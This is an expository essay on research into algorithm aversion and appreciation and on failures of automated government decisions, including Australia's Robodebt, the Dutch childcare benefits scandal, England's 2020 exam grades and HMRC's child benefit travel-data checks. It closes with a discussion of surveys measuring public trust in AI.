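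In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it was the average guess of other people (*d* = 0.42). Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged people's guesses. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to forecast the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to trust the algorithm less.

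People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In another experiment, some people got advice from an algorithm and learned that it was based on 314 people's estimates, while others got just one of those people's estimates. The algorithm's advice deserved a weight close to 1, but people gave it 0.34.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants were not averse to the model until they had seen it perform. People's choices also depend on whose estimate is the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of people chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. So some apparent distrust of algorithms is overconfidence in oneself. The same may be true of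 experts. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who had received the algorithm's advice.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 people. Of the factors examined, only information suggesting that the advice was good independently affected how much weight people gave it. The word "algorithm" may suggest to people that the advice is good until they see the algorithm make a mistake.

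### How recent reviews reconcile the results

By 2025 several teams had combined the results of these experiments, and the largest differences they found were between kinds of decision. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 people. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they see it as more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the decision to be tailored to the individual. People preferred AI where both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and preferred humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50). An effect of −0.50 means that a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 64% of the time.

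The table splits the results by both conditions, after Qin and colleagues had removed eight extreme values. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

| | Tailoring seen as unnecessary | Tailoring seen as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

A reputation for competence is therefore not enough to make people prefer AI. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. The theory predicts averages better than single cases. Even in the favourable top-left cell, the researchers estimated that about 80% of comparable studies would find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a preference for humans. The claim that competence is not enough depends most on the top-right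 cell, which has only 14 samples.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans (*d* = −0.21). Resistance to AI was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. It had faded over two decades and was close to zero in the most recent years, especially for judgements of competence. The effects were smaller in more realistic studies, so some of the aversion in older papers may come from asking people to imagine a machine they had never used. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) likewise found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) still found that customers respond less favourably to AI on average.

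These reviews probably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted most negatively to robots, while Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated robots more than intangible algorithms. An average near zero can also hide a split between people who prefer algorithms and people who prefer humans. In *In Praise of Computation*, people choosing between a human and an algorithm split about equally across a range of settings. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

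Another review, by Manhui Jin and colleagues, separated people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. According to the American Marketing Association's summary, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people who only evaluated the advice rated AI and human advice about equally, while those who had to decide preferred human advice. For example, someone might admire a health plan written by AI but still want a doctor's plan for her own health. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did.

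People can prefer a human adviser when offered the choice and still be swayed by a machine's argument once they have read it. This may explain the apparent conflict with the experiments on flattering advice, where learning that an AI had written a reply lowered people's trust but not the reply's influence. People in those experiments had already read the advice.

None of these averages is a good measure of irrationality. Preferring a human counts as algorithm aversion only if the algorithm is at least as good, but the reviews mostly measure whether people prefer humans, regardless of how well the algorithm performs. A patient who prefers her doctor to a worse diagnostic program adds to the average "aversion" even though she has made no mistake.

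### Why people distrust a better algorithm

Dietvorst and colleagues found little support for an old explanation of their result, that people want a perfect forecast and think only a human could produce one. In every group they asked, people thought the model was more likely than a human to get an answer exactly right.

People believed that humans are better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that were true, a mistake by a fixed formula would be a worse sign than the same mistake by a person, because the formula would go on making it. But in an experiment where all 206 participants practised with feedback, they hardly improved. Their forecasts were off by 29.1 percentiles on average during practice and 28.6 afterwards, while the model was off by 22.6 both times.

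People also worry that a machine will treat them as a standard case, which researchers call uniqueness neglect. Dietvorst's participants thought they were better than the model at treating business students as individuals, but not at treating US states as individuals, so the belief seems to be about people. Jackson Lu, who worked on the review with Qin, told MIT that people want a recruiter or a doctor "who can see them as distinct from other people". *The dark side of artificial intelligence in marketing*, which combined 45 studies, lists uniqueness neglect among the concerns that go with lower trust in AI and less favourable attitudes to it. (Part of the coolness towards empathic replies labelled as AI may have the same source.)

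This worry is sometimes justified. A model that predicts exam results from nine facts about a student can't allow for a tenth, such as a wrist she broke the day before, whereas a teacher who knows about the injury can. But teachers also make allowances that turn out to be wrong, which is one reason simple models so often beat experts on average.

The remaining explanation is that people dislike having no say in the result or not knowing how the algorithm reached it. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving people some control or an explanation and seeing whether their opinion of the algorithm changes.

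### Letting people adjust the answer

The best-known remedy is to let people change the algorithm's answer slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants forecast students' scores on a maths test, or the airline ranks again. They chose between their own forecasts and a model's, knowing the model's average error. If they chose the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust each one within a limit. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the experiment with forecasts of hourly demand for rental bikes in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025).

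| Experiment | People, all groups | Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model, no adjustment | Chose the model, adjustment allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst, test scores | 288 | 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst, airline ranks | 1,040 | 5 ranks | 47% | 75% |
| Dietvorst, test scores | 816 | 2 percentiles | 47% | 68% |
| Bohlen, bike rentals | 280 | 50 bikes | 51% | 74% |

The size of the allowed adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In the experiment with the 2-percentile limit, other groups could adjust by 5 or 10 percentiles, and 71% of each chose the model. On average, people adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

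People's adjustments often make forecasts worse, but here the losses were small compared with the gain from using the model, so the groups that could adjust were usually more accurate. Although 77% of people chose the model when they could overrule 10 of the 20 airline forecasts by as much as they liked, they were no more accurate than people who could change nothing. In a later experiment, people saw the model's forecasts first and the results afterwards. Being able to adjust the forecasts kept them from losing confidence when the model made mistakes, the reaction that had driven people away in 2015.

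I find this remedy slightly troubling. The model in the test-score task was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so letting people move its answer by 2 gives them almost no power over the outcome, and mostly just the feeling of having some. That is harmless, even helpful, when the model is better than they are. But people in the first three experiments decided before seeing any forecasts, and they could not tell from the offer of control whether the model deserved their trust, since a company with a poor algorithm could make the same offer.

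### Explanations, and other remedies

Showing people how an algorithm works has had mixed results. Bohlen and colleagues showed half of their participants graphs of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, raised or lowered the model's forecast. Among participants who had to choose, 64% of those shown the graphs picked the model, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People shown the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, but the study would have needed well over a thousand participants to detect an effect of that size reliably.

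The researchers suspect that people glanced at the graphs once and did not think about them. Earlier studies that Bohlen and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, aversion fell when people could understand the algorithm's reasoning. In another, people were no more likely to follow a simple model they could inspect than a complex one they couldn't.

Counting how many people accept the model may also be the wrong way to judge an explanation. A good explanation should make people more likely to accept sound forecasts and reject bad ones. These two effects could cancel out, leaving overall use unchanged and making the explanation look like a failure.

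*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the methods had a small effect (0.23, on a scale much like *d*). Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect (0.55). Two of the methods the researchers consider most promising are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

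Neither method gives people much evidence about whether the algorithm is right. Popularity is a weak guide to accuracy, as the ratings of flattering chatbots showed, and describing a decision about someone's job application as an objective calculation could hide the judgement it requires. If a company used these methods to win acceptance for an algorithm it knew to be unreliable, that would be manipulation as defined here. Publishing the algorithm's error rate next to that of the people it replaces would inform users better, though it might persuade fewer of them. Dietvorst's participants knew the model's average error on the test scores, and fewer than half chose it when they couldn't adjust it.

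### When distrust is a mistake

Whether someone should trust an algorithm depends on how well it works for her, which its average accuracy may not show. Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people and is right about 900 of them, while human assessors would be right about 800. Of these people, 900 have ordinary circumstances, and the program is right about 855 of them, or 95%. The other 100 have unusual circumstances, and it is right about only 45 of them. If the human assessors are right 80% of the time for both groups, people with ordinary circumstances should prefer the program and those with unusual circumstances should prefer a human. Someone in the smaller group who says the program doesn't understand her case is correct, but researchers who looked only at averages would classify her as averse to algorithms.

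Distrusting a model is irrational only if the model is good at what the person needs. In Dietvorst's experiments, accurate forecasts earned participants more money, so the model's accuracy served their interests. A chatbot that accurately predicts which book a sponsor can sell a user doesn't help her. For personal advice, there is often no record of accuracy to consult. Nobody knows, for example, how often chatbots correctly explain a partner's silence, so calling someone irrational for preferring a friend's opinion would assume, without evidence, that the chatbot's is more accurate.

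People can also trust algorithms too much, and remedies for aversion can make this worse. In the labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people who thought well of AI corrected fewer of its errors. Weight on advice is not enough to detect this problem by itself, because it measures how far people move towards the advice, not whether they should. For example, one of the forecasts that Logg and colleagues passed on as advice gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened. Anyone whose own estimate was higher than 12% would have made it less accurate by moving towards the advice.

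Combining human and machine judgement does not reliably solve this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. To gain from the combination, people have to know when to overrule the machine. Some manage this: in the bike experiment, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and all but one of those 68 had been able to see its forecasts. But most participants did not beat it, and a company can't assume that a human reviewer will catch the important errors.

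The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people judged officials more harshly after thinking about AI as an alternative. An official who makes a biased or careless decision may therefore lose trust partly because people can now imagine AI doing the job.

Participants in these experiments could refuse the algorithm, and refusing cost them a few dollars at most. A person whose benefit or grade depends on an automated decision system usually cannot refuse it, and her distrust will not change the result unless someone is able and willing to review her case.

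## Failures of automated public decisions and surveys of trust

The models in those experiments forecast more accurately than the people who rejected them, but governments have also used software whose results people were right to distrust.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australian law bases each fortnightly income support payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019 the government looked for old overpayments with a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Software compared the earnings people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the year, or over the period the employer had named. The Department of Human Services then demanded repayment of any benefits above what the person would have been owed on that steady income.

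Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and properly claims benefits in the second half, when she earns nothing. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, someone earning A$500 should get A$200 less than the full payment. She received the full payment for 13 fortnights, so the calculation produces a false debt of A$2,600. The 10% penalty that the scheme could add automatically raises the bill to A$2,860.

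Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. In the example, it also understates her income for some fortnights, showing A$500 when she earned A$1,000. But she wasn't claiming benefits then, so there is nothing to refund and the two mistakes do not cancel out.

Irregular pay is common. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, cites 2014 figures showing that pay varied between pay periods for around 53% of casual workers. It also quotes a former student who had worked full-time for six months before claiming a study allowance, a case almost identical to the one above.

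The inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of its report, which called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Before Robodebt, staff had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which staff would have needed 43 years to review at the old rate. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

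It could work that fast because the people accused had to do the checking. They had to show what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had gone out of business. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have requested or compelled the records itself.

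Several design choices made it harder to contest a debt. Drawing on "behavioural insights", staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. The website then asked them to confirm their employer's name and the total they had earned. Many did, because the total was right, and nobody warned them that the department would average it and bill them. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. These choices resemble the dark patterns in companion apps, since the confirmation screen used people's honest answers against them.

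Many people never answered, often because the letter had gone to an old address. Only about 40% had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected to average most people's incomes by default. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

The scheme failed mainly because it treated an average as proof of a debt, which the law did not allow. Software bugs, such as counting some earnings twice, caused very little of the failure, and the averaging worked as intended. Government lawyers had raised the legal concern in 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. Automation made it possible to use averaging on a large scale, and it removed the staff who might have noticed that a person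 had been out of work for half the year.

### How long it took to stop

By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but ministers defended it. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Officials cited his report for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

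People could also appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department corrected those individual cases but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so others with the same problem could not learn of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the practice was not permissible, and officials never had it finalised. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning. By then, two people had challenged the practice in the Federal Court, and the Solicitor-General had advised the government that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

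The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had hidden the problem by intentionally misleading others. One misled another department while preparing the proposal in 2015, and the other misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigation cleared four other people. It did not recommend prosecutions, because too little of the evidence would have been admissible in a criminal court.

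The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the royal commission, gives a similar total of debts for about 433,000 people, or around A$4,000 each. Some of them had probably been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones.

Compensation took longer still. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people received about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. SBS reports that the first settlement had not taken account of what the royal commission later uncovered. About 125,000 people registered for the second, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

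*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, in the Deniliquin Pastoral Times, puts the overall cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, while the budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. At the hearing, the judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The fact that a death followed a notice does not prove that the notice caused it, and the same caution applies to the lawsuits against chatbot companies. But the commission had no doubt that the scheme caused widespread distress.

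### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a model to score parents' applications for childcare allowance by risk, and one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, they did not learn why the model had given a parent a high score.

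A review could be ruinous because recovery was all or nothing. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the fees, she could have to repay all of it. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and that some had to repay everything they had ever received because of very small mistakes.

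In this case, the software helped select who came under suspicion, but how much they lost depended on how officials and judges interpreted the law. The wrongful recoveries date back to 2004, nine years before the risk model, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A model that ignored nationality would have spread the hardship more fairly without reducing it much. Proportionate repayment would have greatly reduced the harm, even with a biased model.

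Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. Some of these families may have had other serious problems, so it is unclear how many removals the debts caused. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the state had been "blind to people, blind to justice".

### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools, the English exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, its model made little use of the estimates. It predicted each school's spread of grades from the school's recent results and the earlier attainment of this year's students, then assigned those grades in the teachers' rank order. A brilliant student at a school that rarely produced top grades could therefore miss one, however well she had done.

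Nearly 40% of the A-level grades released on 13 August 2020 were lower than the teachers' estimates. In very small classes, students kept the teachers' estimates because there was too little past data to model, which tended to help private schools. Students could not appeal by arguing that the model had graded them wrongly. After four days of protest, the government let students keep the teacher's grade if it was higher.

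The model kept national results close to those of earlier years, as the minister responsible had asked. Teachers' estimates alone would have raised the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades from about a quarter to well over a third. The model therefore forecast national results better than teachers' estimates did, but individual students still had good reason to object. A grade is supposed to record what one student has achieved, and no model could work that out from the results of earlier students at the same school. The main fault was the policy of making individuals' grades fit a target distribution.

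### Child benefit and unused plane tickets

About 6.9 million families receive British child benefit, and they generally have to live in the UK to qualify. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), which pays it, used Home Office travel records to find parents who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the scheme failed publicly in autumn 2025 after a promising pilot.

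Both departments knew that the records were unreliable on their own, because they listed people who had booked a flight but not taken it. So in the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a parent was still working in Britain. For the full launch, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The search also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the launch.

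HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 families and then asked them to prove they lived in the UK. Anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. One family came under suspicion because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned through Dublin and across the land border, where nobody records crossings. When HMRC finally checked its own payroll records, it restored more than 5,300 payments automatically.

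In a letter to Parliament, Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, put the final count at about 14,400 eligible families and 9,300 ineligible ones (39%). In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families (90%) were eligible. Early figures had made the scheme look far worse because eligible claimants answered quickly and were cleared first. By December, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible. The 39% may be somewhat too high, because HMRC ends payments to people who do not reply, and some of them may have been eligible.

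The scheme also saved an estimated £60 million, so the underlying idea was sound. HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making, since staff decided each suspension. But those staff worked from a software-generated list, without the check that would have shown which names did not belong on it. The harm came from dropping that check and from stopping payments before asking families any questions. HMRC resumed the scheme in March 2026 with the check restored, and gave families a month to reply before stopping their payments. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases, and almost half of those families were ineligible.

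### What the failures had in common

In all four cases, people struggled to find out why the system had judged them as it did, or to reach someone who could change the result. Involving staff did not solve this, because they needed both access to the evidence and the authority to overturn the decision. Dutch officials reviewed files by hand without knowing why those files were considered suspicious, and the staff who took calls about Robodebt were told to send people back to the website.

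The time taken to correct the mistake varied widely. England withdrew its grades after four days, HMRC changed its process two to four weeks after problems emerged, and Robodebt continued for almost three years after the press had exposed it. One likely reason for the difference is how easily people could see that others were affected too. English students all got their results on the same morning, compared them with their teachers' estimates and had schools to speak for them. Robodebt's letters reached people one at a time, many of them poor. A person who gets an unexplained bill may well assume that the mistake is hers, and official denial makes that assumption last longer.

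The royal commission recommended that governments that automate decisions provide a clear route to a review, explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules. Australia has since moved away from this in at least one service. A tool now classifies older people's needs for care at home, and human assessors lost the power to override its classification on 1 November 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The Ombudsman decided in April 2026 to investigate, and the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed the decision in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). An investigation is not a finding of fault, but the tool lacks the kind of human check whose absence did so much damage before.

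### Whether trust fell afterwards

Good before-and-after measurements of trust are rare, and they mostly cover whole populations instead of the people harmed. *Accountability and justice* states that Robodebt undermined people's willingness to engage with and trust government services. This is plausible, but it comes from a document arguing for an inquiry. The National Audit Office reports that the child benefit scheme harmed public trust, citing press coverage and parliamentary scrutiny, not a survey.

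Complaints are a poor measure of how many people were upset, because most people who get their money back do not go on to complain or seek compensation. HMRC pointed out that complaints and compensation had stayed low. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in total to 51 people, or about one in 280 of the families it had wrongly cut off.

The best figures come from the Netherlands, where the share of residents giving the government a passing grade fell from two thirds in October 2020 to 46% in April 2021, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Much less confidence in Dutch politics after allowance scandal, stalling formation* (2021). The government resigned over the allowance scandal between those dates. When asked why they had lost confidence, many people named the scandal, but many also named the slow negotiations to form a new government.

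The pandemic makes the cause even harder to identify. Snel, Engbersen and colleagues, in *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie*, found that trust in the government fell from 69% to 29% in about the first year and a half of the pandemic. Trust was unusually high at the start because people often rally behind their government in a crisis, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. Trust has not recovered. Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* puts trust in parliament at 25% and in politicians at 21%, but by then people had many grievances besides the scandal.

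The public also did not distrust institutions in proportion to their responsibility. Otjes writes in *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* that outrage over the scandal did not reduce faith in the prime minister, Mark Rutte, as a leader. Confidence in the judiciary was close to 80% in late 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low*, even though judges had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. A general survey may therefore be better evidence of whom the public blames than of what went wrong.

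None of these surveys covered software. After the exam grades came out, YouGov polled UK adults for BCS, the British professional body for computing, and found that 53% had no faith in any organisation to use algorithms to make decisions about them. Nobody had asked the same question beforehand, so the poll cannot show how much of this distrust was new.

A stronger study would follow people whom a system had wrongly accused and similar people it had not flagged. The Dutch risk model offers a way to do this, because parents who scored just below the threshold for review were probably much like those just above it.

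### What surveys of trust in AI measure

Most large surveys ask about "AI" in general. The broadest is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 66% used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it. Willingness was lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%). People had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety.

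The trend depends on the question asked. The table compares that survey's results in 17 countries it also covered in 2022 with two series from the United States, one by Pew Research Center and one by Gallup with Bentley University. Each American survey covered several thousand adults.

| Survey | What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | They are willing to rely on AI | 52% (2022) | 43% (2024) |
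| Pew | They are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 50% (2025) |
| Gallup and Bentley | They trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly | 21% (2023) | 31% (2025) |

The first two results suggest growing unease and the third suggests a little more confidence. All three can be true, since the same person may have become more comfortable with how her bank uses AI and more worried about her children's jobs. She may also be alarmed by AI because she thinks it works, so concern doesn't necessarily mean distrust.

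These surveys provide little evidence about public trust in systems like Robodebt. Respondents asked about "AI" today probably think of ChatGPT, whereas Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic. Someone might trust a chatbot with a recipe but still not want any software to calculate what they owe the state.

### Why people use what they say they distrust

People's use of AI has still risen. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT grew from 18% in 2023 to 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

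It is often reasonable to use a chatbot without trusting it much. A person can ask it to draft an email, then read the draft and correct it. She can also avoid asking it questions where a mistake would be serious. Other people have less choice, because their employer expects them to use AI or a search engine puts an AI answer at the top of the page.

General distrust of AI is a poor guide to behaviour, partly because it combines views on jobs, privacy, fake videos and the companies involved, while the decision to use a chatbot for a particular task depends on whether it will save time. Distrust also doesn't guarantee that people will use AI carefully. In the Melbourne survey, about two thirds of employees who used AI at work admitted having relied on its output without checking it.

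Use is even weaker evidence of trust when the service is public. A parent who was wrongly cut off will keep claiming child benefit, because nobody else pays it. If she has lost faith in the system, she is more likely to show it by not applying for another benefit or by being afraid to report a change of address, and surveys about AI don't cover either.
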